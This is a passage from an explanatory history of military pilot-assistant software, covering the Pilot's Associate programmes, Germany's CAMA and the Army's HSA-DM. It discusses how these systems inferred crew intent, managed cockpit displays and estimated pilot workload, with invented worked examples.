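This approach depends on knowing roughly how long each method will take. That is hard to estimate for a route search, because dense defences can slow it down just when a late answer is most dangerous. The scheduling also takes some computing time. Lizza, Banks and Whelan describe the second prototype as a success but give no response times or count of missed deadlines.

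McDonnell's Demonstration 3 used several of these ideas. The engineers rated knowledge sources for importance and urgency, and connected the blackboard to a real-time operating system, which schedules work by deadline. When a task in the task network became active, it posted a marker on the blackboard. The marker triggered the knowledge sources that monitored the task, worked out what information the pilot needed for it, or carried out actions the pilot had authorised.

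The demonstration took place in new versions of the laboratory simulator and dome. It offered two missions for a pair of aircraft, one against a fixed target such as a fuel store and the other against a column of tanks. The team could change the threats, weapons and weather, so the software had to handle more than one prepared sequence of events. In a paper for a May 1991 symposium, Lizza, Banks and Whelan reported that the first phase was complete, so Demonstration 3 had taken place by then, though October 1990 is the only date they give. They write that the new architecture enabled the system to achieve its speed goals, but warn that any claim of real-time performance had to allow for the system's limited functions.

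### From unlimited computing to ordinary processors

After Demonstration 2, DARPA dropped its policy of unlimited computing power and told the programme to aim for processors that an existing or planned aircraft could carry. Lizza, Banks and Whelan attribute this change to the "resounding success" of Demonstration 2. They must mean mainly Lockheed's demonstration, since McDonnell's had completed only one segment. According to the Good Science Project, Lockheed's demonstration pleased the Air Force so much that it hoped to have a system ready to help fly missions within three years.

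The contractors were to spend the rest of the first phase on a fully functional prototype that didn't have to run in real time. In the second phase, they would fit it into hardware similar to an aircraft's. McDonnell chose an advanced version of the Navy's F/A-18 as its model. The processors had to have realistic architecture and performance, but they didn't have to be approved for flight, because some of the newer ones were expensive or hard to obtain.

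This also changed the purpose of the work. The engineers were now to start with what the pilot needed and use any technique that provided it, including conventional software, rather than explore uses for artificial intelligence.

As one step towards making the system faster, the programme moved from LISP to C++ and a general-purpose microprocessor, the MIPS R3000, for its second phase. LISP was flexible and made it easy to try new ideas, and DARPA had invested heavily in hardware for it. In 1983, the agency approved $6 million for Texas Instruments to put a LISP processor on a single chip, on condition that the company spent the same amount on related software. The Good Science Project reports that applications like the Pilot's Associate were the main reason for the award.

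The eventual goal was to convert the software from LISP to Ada, the Pentagon's standard programming language. Delegates at the 1990 workshop suspected that the conversion would be harder than expected and might produce inefficient code. At the 1991 symposium, a Canadian delegate asked why the team was not converting the software straight away, and was told that the operating software for running Ada on several processors was not mature enough.

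### What happened to Demonstration 4

The second phase was supposed to end with Demonstration 4, the most demanding test of the programme. According to Lizza's group, a pilot would fly full missions in a simulator with the associate running in real time, partly on aircraft-type processors. The system would do about as much as in Demonstration 3. The test would use several scenarios to measure how useful the system was to a fighter pilot, which no earlier demonstration had done. If the results were good, the Air Force might try a similar system in a real aircraft.

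No public report appears to give a date, running speed or measurements of pilot performance for Demonstration 4. Several later accounts mention tests with pilots, and some of these probably refer to that demonstration.

The most informative account is in AGARD's *Combat Automation for Airborne Weapon Systems* (1993), the proceedings of an October 1992 symposium. Irving Statler of NASA, in his evaluation of the meeting, summarised a retrospective on the programme by J. K. Ramage of Wright Laboratory. Tests had shown that the planner for preparing a mission in advance and the error detector were generally useful, but the pilots' comments on the tactical planner were "uniformly negative".

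This is a serious result because quick advice on immediate threats was one of the main reasons for making the system fast. But Statler does not say how many pilots took part, which contractor's system they used, or whether the advice was wrong, late or merely unwelcome. He also admits to a strong bias towards designing automation around people, and he says the programme began more than 16 years earlier, when it was really about six. His summary is good evidence that pilots disliked the tactical planner, but not of how well it performed.

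People who worked on the programme remembered it more favourably. In *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality*, David S. (2013), Lockheed's technical lead, recalled that Air Force pilots praised the final demonstration and that it was also a technical success. He was writing more than twenty years later and had an obvious interest in the outcome. His account doesn't necessarily contradict Statler's, since pilots could have liked the system as a whole and still rejected its tactical advice.

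T. D. Aldern made a similar claim in Wright Laboratory's proceedings of a 1994 workshop in Cambridge, England. Aldern described a tool that let pilots set the associate's preferences and permissions before a flight, and reported that it had achieved "pilot acceptance, trust and teamwork" during a "manned system evaluation" of the Pilot's Associate. The evaluation sounds like Demonstration 4, but Aldern does not use that name or give any scores.

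In the same volume, Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell date the completion of the Pilot's Associate programmes to 1991 and 1992. The final evaluation may have shown that a complete associate could run in real time, but software designers at the workshop in September 1994 still questioned whether an integrated electronic crew member could do so. They said that many of the parts existed but that nobody had integrated them.

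## Inferring what the crew intends to do

Quick advice is of little use if the associate is planning for something the pilot is no longer trying to do. A pilot who gives up an attack may simply turn for home, and software that misses the change will keep planning the attack run. A human crew member could ask what was happening, but Rouse and colleagues designed the fighter's associate to make recommendations without questioning the pilot during air combat, so it had to infer the pilot's intentions.

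*Intent estimation* means working out, from the crew's actions and the situation, which task or goal the crew is pursuing. Artificial intelligence researchers call the general problem *plan recognition*, which means searching a library of known plans for the one that best explains the observed actions. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) reports that both military programmes relied mainly on logical deduction from the mission plan and from what the aircraft could do. The designers also discussed measuring the pilot's brain and body signals and generally agreed that this would help, but they mostly left it out, partly because the technology was not ready.

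### From an action to a goal

The clearest step-by-step account comes from McDonnell's side of the fighter programme. McCoy and Boys, in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, started from a human performance model, a tool that engineers normally use to predict how an operator will behave. Such a model begins with a situation, works out what the situation demands of the pilot, picks a plan and a procedure, and ends with an action. McCoy and Boys proposed to run the model backwards:

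1. The software observes an action through the stick, throttle, switches, touch screen, helmet sight or voice system.
2. It matches the action to a known task or procedure.
3. It infers the purpose of that procedure from the current part of the mission, the pilot's other recent tasks and the known threats.
4. It infers which goal or demand the pilot is trying to satisfy.
5. It works out what situation would lead a pilot to act this way, and compares that with the situation the other modules report.

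Suppose the pilot opens the "Systems" menu. The menu structure shows only that the pilot wants something from that part of the associate. But if there have been signs of engine trouble, the pilot probably wants the detailed engine display. McCoy and Boys compare these two steps to grammar and meaning in a language. If System Status also reports a failing engine, the last step confirms the guess. If it reports a healthy one, either the guess is wrong or the pilot has noticed something the sensors missed.

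Matching an action to a procedure is hard because pilots do several things at once. The software first checks whether the action fits a procedure it has already inferred to be under way. If it does, the inference becomes stronger, and the software could express that strength as a probability. If it doesn't, the inference may be wrong, or the pilot may have begun something else alongside the first procedure. The action may also be a one-off, such as a glance at the fuel page during an attack.

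Pilots could also tell the associate what they wanted. A command could be as simple as pressing a switch, or more complex, such as "fence check", which tells the software to set up the weapons and sensors before the aircraft crosses the front line. The software has to break a complex command down into steps, but it doesn't have to infer the pilot's purpose.

Once the software has identified a procedure, it can prepare the information for the remaining steps. If the pilot skips one, it can give a reminder or, with permission, carry out the step. But an unexpected action is not necessarily a mistake. McCoy and Boys wanted the software to consider several explanations: its own information was out of date, the pilot had left out a step or taken a wrong one, or the pilot was unaware of some part of the situation. The right response depends on the explanation, because a warning that helps a pilot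 who has made a mistake would irritate one who has changed the plan on purpose.

McDonnell's working software did much less than the design McCoy and Boys described. According to AGARD, the monitor in Demonstration 3 compared the pilot's actions with the active tasks in the task network and judged whether those tasks were still appropriate. The team did not implement the functions for detecting pilot errors or estimating what the pilot was aware of, so the software could not reliably tell a mistake from a change of plan.

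### Lockheed's plan-goal graph

Lockheed's team organised the same kind of knowledge as a *plan-goal graph*, which links goals to the plans that can achieve them. Rouse and colleagues at Search Technology called the graph the key to the system's architecture. One of them, Norman Geddes, presented a paper in 1985 on inferring intent from "scripts and plans", and another in 1986 on using differences between individuals to infer it.

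*Method and system for dynamic business process management* (Geddes and Hosmer, 2005) uses "script" to mean a sequence of actions that the designer has specified fully or in part. Scripts work well for routines such as the checks before landing, where the steps usually follow a set order. They work less well in combat, because a pilot may reach the same goal through different actions each time. Five steps that the pilot can do in any order have 120 possible sequences, but a graph only has to record that all five serve the same goal.

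Here is a small invented part of such a graph:

- **Goal: survive the missile site**
  - Plan: hide from its radar
    - Goal: put a hill between the aircraft and the site
      - Action: descend
  - Plan: break the radar's track
    - Action: turn sharply
    - Action: release decoys
- **Goal: destroy the tanks**
  - Plan: attack at low level
    - Goal: reach the start of the attack run
      - Action: descend
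      - Action: select a weapon

If the pilot descends, the software can trace the action up to either of the two main goals, surviving or attacking the target. If a missile site has just appeared and the target is still 60 kilometres away, survival is the better explanation. If the pilot then selects a weapon, the attack becomes more likely. A sharp turn after that would again suggest that the pilot is evading the missile site, or it might mean that the pilot is pursuing both goals at once.

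The graph also helps the associate choose its advice. If the pilot descends to hide but no hill is high enough, the software can move up the graph to the survival goal and look for another plan that serves it, such as releasing decoys. A program that had recognised only a descent could not suggest an alternative, because it would have no goal to work from.

Rouse and colleagues also wanted the associate to adapt its responses to each pilot's flying style. That could make the inference more accurate, because a turn that is normal for one pilot may be an evasive manoeuvre for another. But Lockheed's demonstrations involved too little pilot action to test this properly.

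Geddes also used the idea outside the cockpit. The patent by Geddes and Hosmer, filed in 2000, covers software for managing a company's operations, and one version includes an "intent interpreter".

### Small-arms fire that no sensor detects

In the Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the Crew Intent Estimator, a component of the Cockpit Information Manager, inferred what the crew intended to do. It compared the crew's actions and outside events with the mission plan in the task network. It then used the goals and side effects of each task to estimate whether the crew was following the plan or attempting something else. If the crew seemed to be attempting something else, the estimator could change the task network, and every module that relied on the network would then work from the new tasks.

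The Estimator mattered most when the aircraft's sensors missed something. Detecting an enemy started Actions on Contact automatically, but the crew's reaction might be the only sign of rifle or machine-gun fire from the ground.

Miller gives this case as the main example. Suppose the helicopter is flying towards an area it has to scout, and the task network lists the current task as "Ingress", the flight in. Soldiers hidden in a tree line open fire. The inference would then run roughly as follows:

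1. The pilot turns hard and drops towards lower ground. This doesn't fit the planned route, but the pilot may only be avoiding a power line or another aircraft.
2. A crew member slews a weapon, which means swinging it round to point in a new direction. An obstacle would not explain this.
3. The crew makes a radio call. A report to the other helicopters or to headquarters is a normal part of meeting an enemy.
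4. The Estimator compares the whole pattern with a *template*, a stored description of the behaviour typical of a task. The pattern matches Actions on Contact.
5. The Estimator marks Actions on Contact as active in the task network, although the aircraft has not detected a threat.

From then on, the associate can support a crew under fire instead of one on a routine flight. It still has no data on the soldiers' exact position or weapons, because the template identifies only the crew's task. The direction of the weapon might give a rough bearing, but a route planner would need more to find a safe way round.

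Miller does not explain how the Estimator scored a match or how many matching actions it needed, and refers readers to a 1997 paper by R. Andes for the mechanism. Requiring only two matching actions would let the software respond early, but it would often be wrong. It would make fewer mistakes if it waited for every action in the template, but by then the helicopter might have flown out of range.

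The design covered more than this one task. In Miller's two-minute example scenario, the crew meets an unexpected threat, manoeuvres to avoid detection, scans the area with the sensors and sends a report. The Estimator then infers that the crew has decided to fight and activates an "Attack" task, which includes choosing a position and a weapon. However, Boeing's team had implemented intent estimation only for Actions on Contact in the full-mission simulations of 1998, so those tests could not show whether the software could follow a crew from one intention to the next.

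### Why a deliberate attack looks the same

A crew that attacks on purpose takes many of the same actions as a crew caught by surprise. The table gives a plausible reason for each action in both cases.

| Observed action | Crew under unexpected fire | Crew making a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp turn and descent | To get out of the line of fire | To approach behind cover |
| Weapon slewing | To shoot back | To aim at the chosen target |
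| Radio call | To report the contact | To coordinate with other helicopters |

A template made of these three actions fits both columns. If it belongs to Actions on Contact, the software will start that task by mistake during a planned attack. The copilot needs the weapons display to attack, but the software is then more likely to favour the displays for finding a threat and getting away from it.

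Pilots in the 1998 simulations found the recognition fairly accurate overall, but they reported that the associate sometimes started Actions on Contact when they meant to continue past a threat. The Estimator may not have caused all of these false alarms, because a detected threat also started the task automatically, whatever the crew intended. Miller lists deliberate attacks as a separate problem to correct before the flight demonstration. The team planned either to block Actions on Contact more effectively during an attack or to make the software better at distinguishing the two intentions.

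Probability shows why more templates of the same kind would not have solved this. If the crew must be doing one of the two things, then:

odds of contact after the actions = odds before × P(actions | contact) / P(actions | attack)

P(actions | contact) is the probability of these actions if the crew has come under fire, and P(actions | attack) is their probability in a deliberate attack. In an invented example, a crew under fire turns sharply 90 per cent of the time, slews a weapon 80 per cent of the time and makes a radio call 70 per cent of the time. For a deliberate attack, the figures are 60, 90 and 70 per cent. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the three actions are independent once the crew's task is fixed.

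The probability of seeing all three actions is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for a crew under fire and 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.378 for an attacking one. The actions therefore multiply the odds of contact by only 1.33. The radio call does not change the odds because it is equally likely in both cases.

The mission plan makes much more difference. On the flight in, far from any target, contact might be nine times as likely as an attack before the crew does anything. The three actions raise those odds to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92 per cent. Near a planned target, an attack might start out nine times as likely as contact, and the same actions then raise the probability of contact to only about 13 per cent. A rule that blocks Actions on Contact near the target would therefore remove many false alarms, but it would also make the software slower to recognise a real ambush there, where one is likely.

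Researchers were already exploring this approach while the fighter programme was under way. In *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems*, a study for NASA's Ames Research Center, Cooper, Horvitz and Curry (1988) built a prototype that tracked the probabilities of three competing pilot goals over time. It started from the phase of flight and adjusted the probabilities using other evidence, such as the pilot's actions, radar findings or conversations with air traffic control. In one example, the probabilities changed when the researchers reran the same flight with two observations added in successive time periods.

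With probabilities, the software can keep several explanations open, whereas a template either matches or doesn't. It might leave the displays alone when an explanation is 55 per cent likely and change them at 90 per cent. The probabilities are hard to estimate, because somebody has to judge how often crews slew a weapon under fire, and real examples are rare and seldom well recorded. Christopher Miller, who helped design the helicopter's interface, later worked on a probabilistic theory with Goldman and Geib. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* bases that theory on a model of how people carry out plans, whereas most earlier methods used formal descriptions of plans or rules for recognising them.

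### Tactics and goals outside the model

A program that matches actions to a library of plans cannot recognise a plan that isn't in the library. Fighter and helicopter crews have good reason to invent new plans, since an enemy can prepare for familiar tactics. When they do, the software may find no match, or it may find a wrong one because a new tactic usually consists of familiar turns, climbs and switch settings.

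A missing goal causes a similar problem one level higher. Suppose a helicopter crew sees a crashed aircraft and circles low to look for survivors. If the model contains reconnaissance, attack and escape but not rescue, the software will choose from those three. Assigning probabilities to the goals doesn't correct this, because the probabilities add up to 100 per cent even when the right goal isn't on the list. The designers could add an "unknown" goal, but they would have to decide how much unexplained behaviour should count as evidence for it.

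The obvious remedy is a larger library, but building one takes a lot of work, as McCoy and Boys describe. The engineers divided the mission into functions and the functions into tasks, and separated each task into what the pilot perceives, decides and physically does. They had to decide whether the pilot or the computer would do each task better. Then they had to link tasks to events such as the detection of a threat, combine them into procedures, and allow for the different orders in which pilots might carry out the steps. They also had to list what information each procedure required and when.

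The first task list for McDonnell's associate came from how pilots flew the F-15 and F/A-18 at the time. An associate would take over some of those tasks and change others, so even a careful model of the pilot would become partly out of date if the system succeeded.

The helicopter programme had an advantage here because Army doctrine already covered most of a crew's tasks. Miller and Dorneich also found that a shared task model made up for some of the work it required, because it gave engineers, designers and pilots a common language and made the system easier to update for new tactics. Still, the version used in the 1998 simulations could infer only one task.

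Engineers working on airliners also narrowed the problem. Callantine's *Georgia Tech Crew Activity Tracking System* describes a program that followed what a crew was doing in a modern airliner cockpit, focusing mainly on how pilots used the automatic flight modes. This is a more manageable subject than combat because the aircraft has a fixed set of modes and its computers record which one is active.

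Software could instead learn new plans by watching pilots. Miller and Dorneich write that most associate projects considered learning at some point, but few had the money to try it. They name one notable exception, the Learning System for Pilot Aiding, from Keith Levi's group at Honeywell. The group wanted its program to work out both each plan and the information a pilot needs for it. The early results covered only simple cases and were no substitute for writing the model by hand.

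### When the software loses track

At the 1991 symposium in Lisbon, a French delegate, R. Guiot, asked about pilot creativity. The reply, which AGARD printed with the paper by Lizza, Banks and Whelan, was that the pilot was in charge and the associate must not obstruct or stifle creativity, especially in attack. If the software lost track of the pilot's intentions, it should give whatever support it still could and otherwise "remain quiet and non-intrusive" until it could follow them again.

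When the pilot tries a new tactic that matches nothing in the library, the associate can reasonably stop suggesting attack plans but still report a fuel leak, because the leak matters whatever the pilot is trying to do. It can resume its advice once the pilot returns to a familiar procedure.

The rule doesn't help when the software misinterprets the crew's intent without any sign of a problem. In a deliberate attack, for example, the crew's actions may perfectly fit the template for Actions on Contact. McCoy and Boys's last step, comparing the inferred situation with the reported one, should catch some of these errors. But the helicopter's software had to be able to infer small-arms fire that no sensor could detect, so it could not reject that inference just because the sensors showed nothing.

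An associate can also be harder to trust if it doesn't show what it has inferred. Funk and Miller argued in *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* (2001) that even perfect inference might not be enough. In their example, a driver mentions needing milk while a navigation system is giving directions, and the system then tells the driver to turn right. Unless the system shows that it has added the shop to the route, the driver can't tell whether the turn leads to the milk or to the original destination. The driver then has no good reason to follow the instruction, even if it is correct.

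Funk and Miller, who had both worked with these systems, admitted that the fighter's designers had to some extent made the associate too autonomous. They thought a system that adapts to complicated situations must either give its user more work or behave less predictably. Setting up every display keeps the pilot busier, but if the software does it from inferred intent, the displays may change when the pilot doesn't expect it. They therefore thought that inferred intent alone should not control the cockpit. The helicopter's designers had already moved in this direction with a small display that let the crew see and correct the inferred tasks.

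Miller and Dorneich gave similar advice to designers who hoped to infer a person's mental state from brain and body signals. They warned against relying too heavily on any inferred state or intention, because highly trained people in life-threatening situations resent losing control and will resist it.

### Errors and intentions in Germany's CAMA

The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA) was a German system for the crews of military transport aircraft. The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich developed it with DaimlerChrysler Aerospace, the electronics company ESG and DLR, the German aerospace research centre. Its missions combined ordinary flight under air traffic control with low-level flight through defended territory to drop a load.

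CAMA inferred intent from differences between what the pilot did and what the software expected. According to *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000), the expectations came from a normative model of how pilots should fly under handbooks and air traffic regulations, and an adaptive model of the individual pilot's habits. When the pilot's behaviour departed from these, CAMA classified the difference as either an error or an intention, using the mission's objectives and the goals of the flight plan, some of which the pilot entered directly.

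CAMA warned the pilot and proposed a correction after an error, but adapted its own plan after an intentional change, without requiring an explanation. Suppose a pilot turns 20 degrees off the planned route. If there is a thunderstorm ahead, the turn serves the goal of a safe flight, and CAMA should plan a new route from there. A warning is more useful if the sky is clear and the turn leads towards a known missile site.

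This was close to what McCoy and Boys had planned for the fighter, and it made the distinction between mistakes and changes of plan central to the system. That distinction was probably easier to draw in a transport aircraft, because regulations cover much of the flight and give the software a detailed standard for comparison. Low-level flight among missile sites has fewer fixed rules, so a departure from the handbook is weaker evidence of a mistake.

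Ten German Air Force transport pilots tested CAMA in a simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. Each flew a complete mission three times, with bad weather, other air traffic, changing missile sites and a late change of destination. They needed little time to learn the system. Lenz and Onken report that the pilots, who rated CAMA afterwards, thought it increased safety, efficiency and the chance of survival.

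The questionnaire also asked whether the pilots always understood CAMA's actions and whether CAMA made them aware of their own faults. The answers bear on intent, but they are opinions, and Lenz and Onken do not report how often CAMA mistook a deliberate change for an error or the reverse. A pilot might also fail to notice when CAMA silently accepted a mistake as a new plan.

In March 2000, DLR flew CAMA on its research aircraft ATTAS, again with experienced German Air Force transport pilots. The researchers recorded the sensor inputs and the software's internal states so that they could replay the flights in the Munich simulator. With such recordings, they could ask a pilot what he or she had intended by each departure from the plan and compare the answer with CAMA's classification.

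## Choosing what the crew sees

The information on the cockpit's few small screens should change with the crew's tasks. To evade a missile site, a pilot needs the site's position, the shape of the ground and the aircraft's speed and heading. If a fuel pump is also failing and a radio report is due, the information for all three tasks will not fit. The designers of both associates therefore listed each task's *pilot information requirements*, the information a pilot needs to perform it. Their software then fitted this information onto the displays.

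According to Pohlmann and Payne, Boeing's team in Seattle emphasised the crew station information manager, the program that managed the cockpit's information, in Demonstration One. The emphasis was sensible, because a pilot cannot use an assessment until it reaches the cockpit in a readable form.

### What a task requires

Display designers had traditionally worked from sample scenarios. Shalin, Geddes and Mikesell (1992) point out in *Methods and Principles for Determining Task Dependent Interface Content*, a NASA-funded study of airliner displays, that one scenario may combine several unrelated activities, such as dealing with a fault, calling the airline and flying the aircraft. A display designed for that combination may not suit any other. If the designer instead lists the information each activity requires, the software can combine the lists in flight. With 20 activities, of which up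 to three can happen at once, there are 1,350 possible combinations but only 20 lists to write.

A list of names is not enough, because the same speed reading can appear as a number, a dial or a moving tape. Shalin and colleagues therefore gave each item five values:

- **Importance:** how much the item matters when space is short.
- **Scope:** how wide a range of values the pilot must see at once.
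- **Resolution:** how small a difference the pilot must be able to see.
- **Bandwidth:** how often the item changes by an amount that matters.
- **Control:** how far the pilot needs to set the value as well as read it.

Here are some of their values for an airliner pilot using the autopilot to reach a set speed. The highest value in the example is 10.

| Information | Importance | Scope | Resolution | Bandwidth | Control |
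|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot mode | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Current speed | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Speed to reach | 10 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Current altitude | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If the pilot changes the speed by adjusting engine power manually, the goal is the same but the pilot needs different information. The software should then show current speed in finer detail, update it more often, and give less prominence to the autopilot.

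An appendix to the study describes how Lockheed's associate filled its display. The software matched each requirement to a display element that could show it. It then placed the elements in predefined units of space, from the centre of the display outwards in order of importance.

Keith Levi's group at Honeywell, which was trying to generate plans automatically, also tried to calculate these values from the plans. For the manoeuvre against a Doppler radar, its program listed 22 items of information. Heading scored 10 for resolution, because the pilot has to hold a precise course, while engine thrust scored 5. If several parts of a plan needed the same item, the program kept the largest value.

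Engineers who assigned the values themselves were inconsistent with one another, and Shalin and colleagues concluded that the job was too complex for people to do by hand. But nobody had yet tested the automatically calculated values with pilots, so the numbers that determined a pilot's display were uncertain whichever way the designers produced them.

### McDonnell's display manager

In Demonstration 2X, McDonnell's software used scripts to decide which displays had priority. For Demonstration 3, the team replaced these scripts with pilot information requirements linked to the tasks in the task network. The requirements came from pilots, who had described in detail what they did on a mission and what they needed to know at each point.

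According to AGARD, the display manager listed candidate display elements based on the current requirements, the phase of the mission and an assessment of the pilot's workload. It scheduled them by priority, taking account of the pilot's explicit selections. If a current display already met a requirement, the manager marked it as satisfied. If a more important requirement occupied the preferred display, the manager tried an alternative. It continued until it had dealt with every requirement.

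Suppose the pilot needs a threat's position, a picture of the target and the fuel state, in that order of priority. The manager puts the threat's position on the large central screen. The target picture would also be best there, but the threat has priority, so the picture goes on a side screen. The fuel state already appears on another display, so the manager leaves it there.

Filling displays in order of priority is fast, but it can waste space. If the threat can go on either screen but the target picture can go only on the central one, putting the threat in the centre first leaves no room for the picture. Both would fit with the threat on the other screen, but the software has to revisit its earlier choice to find that arrangement.

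At the 1991 symposium, G. H. Hunt, a British delegate, asked whether the displays built by McDonnell's team were good enough for a partnership between pilot and machine. The team replied that they were adequate only for testing and demonstration, and that more intuitive displays would take a concerted effort, including work on the psychology of pilots dealing with an intelligent machine. The team also described its model of the pilot's workload as rudimentary.

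### The helicopter's display loop

The helicopter's Cockpit Information Manager (CIM) could revise its choices. Before the mission, a designer used a data-entry tool to record the information each task needed, the different ways of displaying it, and the pilots' preferences for symbols, screens and the positions of pop-up windows. In flight, the CIM started work whenever the set of active tasks changed. As Miller describes it, the process went like this:

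1. The CIM took the active tasks, in order of priority, and allocated each one to a crew member, to the automation or to a combination of them.
2. It looked up the information requirements for each task. These depended on the allocation, because a pilot who only has to approve a radio report needs less information than one who has to write it.
3. For each requirement, it chose a means of presentation, such as a symbol or a warning tone, and a screen or other channel to carry it.
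4. It kept a record of every shortcoming in the layout, such as missing information, unnecessary changes to the display or an item in an unexpected place.
5. It estimated each crew member's workload in performing the tasks with that layout.
6. It combined the shortcomings and the workload into one score.
7. If there was time, it changed some of its choices and scored the result. When time ran out, it sent the best layout so far to the cockpit.

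This approach suits a cockpit because the CIM always has a usable layout ready after the first pass, though it might miss the best one. Checking every possibility would take too long. With ten pages, one person's three screens could show 720 arrangements, and the two crew members' screens together could show more than 500,000, even before counting symbols and windows.

### Weighing two layouts

Miller names the things that went into the score but gives no weights, so all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a pilot's screens show the map, the fuel page and the radio page when an unexpected threat appears. The pilot now needs the threat's position, the flight instruments and a sensor picture. The sensor picture has an importance of 6. The CIM is comparing two layouts:

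| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages shown | Map, flight, sensor | Map, flight, radio |
| Importance of missing information | 0 | 6 |
| Screens changed | 2 | 1 |
| Pages in an unexpected place | 1 | 0 |
| Estimated workload | 4 | 5 |

Layout B has a slightly higher workload because the pilot would have to call up the sensor page by hand. The penalty for each layout, where lower is better, is:

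penalty = missing information + (2 × screens changed) + (2 × unexpected places) + workload

Layout A scores 0 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 and layout B scores 6 + 2 + 0 + 5 = 13. The lower score wins, so the CIM chooses A and the pilot gets the sensor picture. If the designers raise both weights from 2 to 4 to favor stability, A scores 16 and B scores 15. The CIM then chooses B and leaves the radio page where it is, so the pilot has to do without the sensor picture or call it up manually.

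The importance of the missing item affects the result just as much. With the original weights, if the sensor picture had an importance of only 2, layout B would score 9 and be chosen. Under this kind of scoring, the software changes a screen to show something important but not for a marginal gain. This probably helps explain why, as Miller reports, the CIM recalculated the layout every time the tasks changed but only occasionally altered what the crew saw.

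### From the flight in to the attack

The CIM managed the displays in four ways that the crew could see. It selected pages, selected symbols, placed windows, and panned and zoomed the map. Miller's two-minute scenario of an unexpected threat illustrates all four.

During the flight in, the crew mainly needs to navigate, so the map covers a wide area, mostly ahead of the helicopter. It shows the route, the points the helicopter has to pass and the phase lines, which units use to coordinate their movements. Fine terrain detail matters less at this stage.

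Then an unexpected threat appears and Actions on Contact becomes active. *Page selection* generally gives each crew member a sensor page, the tactical map and a flight page, because the crew has to find the threat and manoeuvre away from it. Another urgent task, such as dealing with a failing engine, could bring up a different set of pages. The main benefit is that the crew doesn't have to press buttons to find these pages while under threat.

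*Symbol selection* changes what appears on each page. The CIM generally removes the navigation symbols from the map and adds the threat's icon, the area its weapons can reach and the area it can see. It removes symbols only when there are too many for the screen or the crew member to handle.

*Pan and zoom* moves the map to the area around the threat and the helicopter's possible escape paths, and enlarges it. If the map goes from showing an area 40 kilometres across to one 10 kilometres across, a valley one kilometre wide takes up a tenth of the screen's width instead of a fortieth, which makes it much easier to judge as a hiding place. But if the new view is centred on the helicopter, a second missile site eight kilometres to the side would be outside it. The software therefore has to choose an area that includes every important threat, even if this means showing less detail.

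Once the Attack task becomes active, the copilot needs to select and control weapons, so a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page.

The scores for the recommended combat position appear in a large pop-up window. If this window always opened in the same place, it could cover the enemy vehicles the crew is about to attack. *Window placement* chooses a position that hides as little as possible while staying close to where the crew expects that type of window. If the window has to cover something, the CIM places it only over less important symbols. The window for accepting a new route, for example, normally appears at the lower right of the map but moves if important targets are there.

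When the attack is over and the helicopter leaves, navigation becomes important again, and the route symbols and the wide view return.

All four kinds of change depend on the same list of tasks. This keeps the screens consistent with one another, but a wrong inference about the crew's intent can affect the pages, symbols and map all at once. Pilots could turn off any of the four behaviours on a settings page called TAILOR, before or during a mission.

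### Why the designers kept familiar pages

The CIM chose from pages the pilots already knew, rather than composing a new screen with exactly the information each situation required. Miller argues that "a truly novel interface, generated dynamically for each situation, is not acceptable" in a military cockpit.

Cockpits follow strict format conventions so that pilots can learn a new system easily and transfer their training between aircraft. A pilot who always finds airspeed in the same corner of the flight page can check it at a glance, but has to search for it on a newly composed screen. In a fight, that search could take more time than the better selection of information saves.

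The potential gain was also smaller than in other fields. Miller contrasts the helicopter with software that helps students search the web. Students have a vast amount of information to search, their needs are hard to predict, and a delay of a few seconds does little harm. A helicopter crew's information and procedures were much more predictable, so the designers could prepare good pages in advance and concentrate on showing the right one quickly.

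Lockheed's method of filling the display from the centre was less conservative. A more important item could presumably push another outwards from its usual place. The helicopter's design avoids most of that movement, but a standard page may contain things the crew doesn't need, and the information for one decision may be spread over two pages. Removing symbols and adding windows only partly solves these problems.

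### The Army's return to adaptive displays

In April 2020, more than twenty years after the CIM's first full simulations, the Army asked industry for ideas on a very similar problem. The aviation news service FlightGlobal reported that the Army was worried pilots could not make sense of all the data from a growing number of sensors. Crews had to search, sort and combine information from several systems to understand their situation. The programme, Holistic Situational Awareness and Decision Making (HSA-DM), was due to start in fiscal 2021. The request came from Fort Eustis, where the Army had also managed the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate.

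Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the technology might go into two planned aircraft, one for attack and reconnaissance and the other for long-range assault. Those plans have since changed. Senior leaders restructured the Army's aviation portfolio to reduce costs, according to *Future Vertical Lift* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The assault aircraft, now called the MV-75 Cheyenne, is still in development. During a week in May 2026, soldiers evaluated its pilot display and the mental workload it involved, according to *Soldier insights help advance Cheyenne development* (Douglas, 2026).

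HSA-DM aims to adapt the display to the pilot's state as well as to the task. The CIM estimated workload from the tasks and the layout, so it would presumably give the same estimate for a fresh pilot and an exhausted one. Godfroy-Cooper, Miller and colleagues say in *Operator State Monitoring for Workload Prediction and Management* that the new system should instead monitor each pilot in flight and adapt the displays and controls to suit. It should also account for likely changes in workload in the next part of the mission.

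Their simulator study, presented in September 2022, dealt with the measurement this would require. Fourteen experimental test pilots flew medical evacuation missions in a Black Hawk simulator. They flew in poor visibility past power lines and towers, and received simulated missile warnings. Every 30 seconds, a sound prompted them to rate their workload from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) with a knob on the control stick. Sensors recorded their brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements. The published results cover only the manual flights of 13 pilots.

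SCOPE, the most successful of three measures based on the controls, combined the pilot's control movements with the helicopter's motion and gave the most weight to vertical movement. Its correlation with the pilots' own ratings averaged 0.45 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.71. A measure of how often and how far the pilot moved the controls averaged 0.41, and one of how abruptly the pilot moved them averaged 0.25. The paper labels these figures R², but they are probably ordinary correlations, because it uses the same label for negative values. If so, SCOPE typically accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings.

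That is a weak basis for rearranging a cockpit. A measure based on control movements also misses the effort of reading a crowded map, and it provides little information when the automation is flying. Brain and eye measurements might supply the missing information, but the published results do not yet show how well they predict workload.
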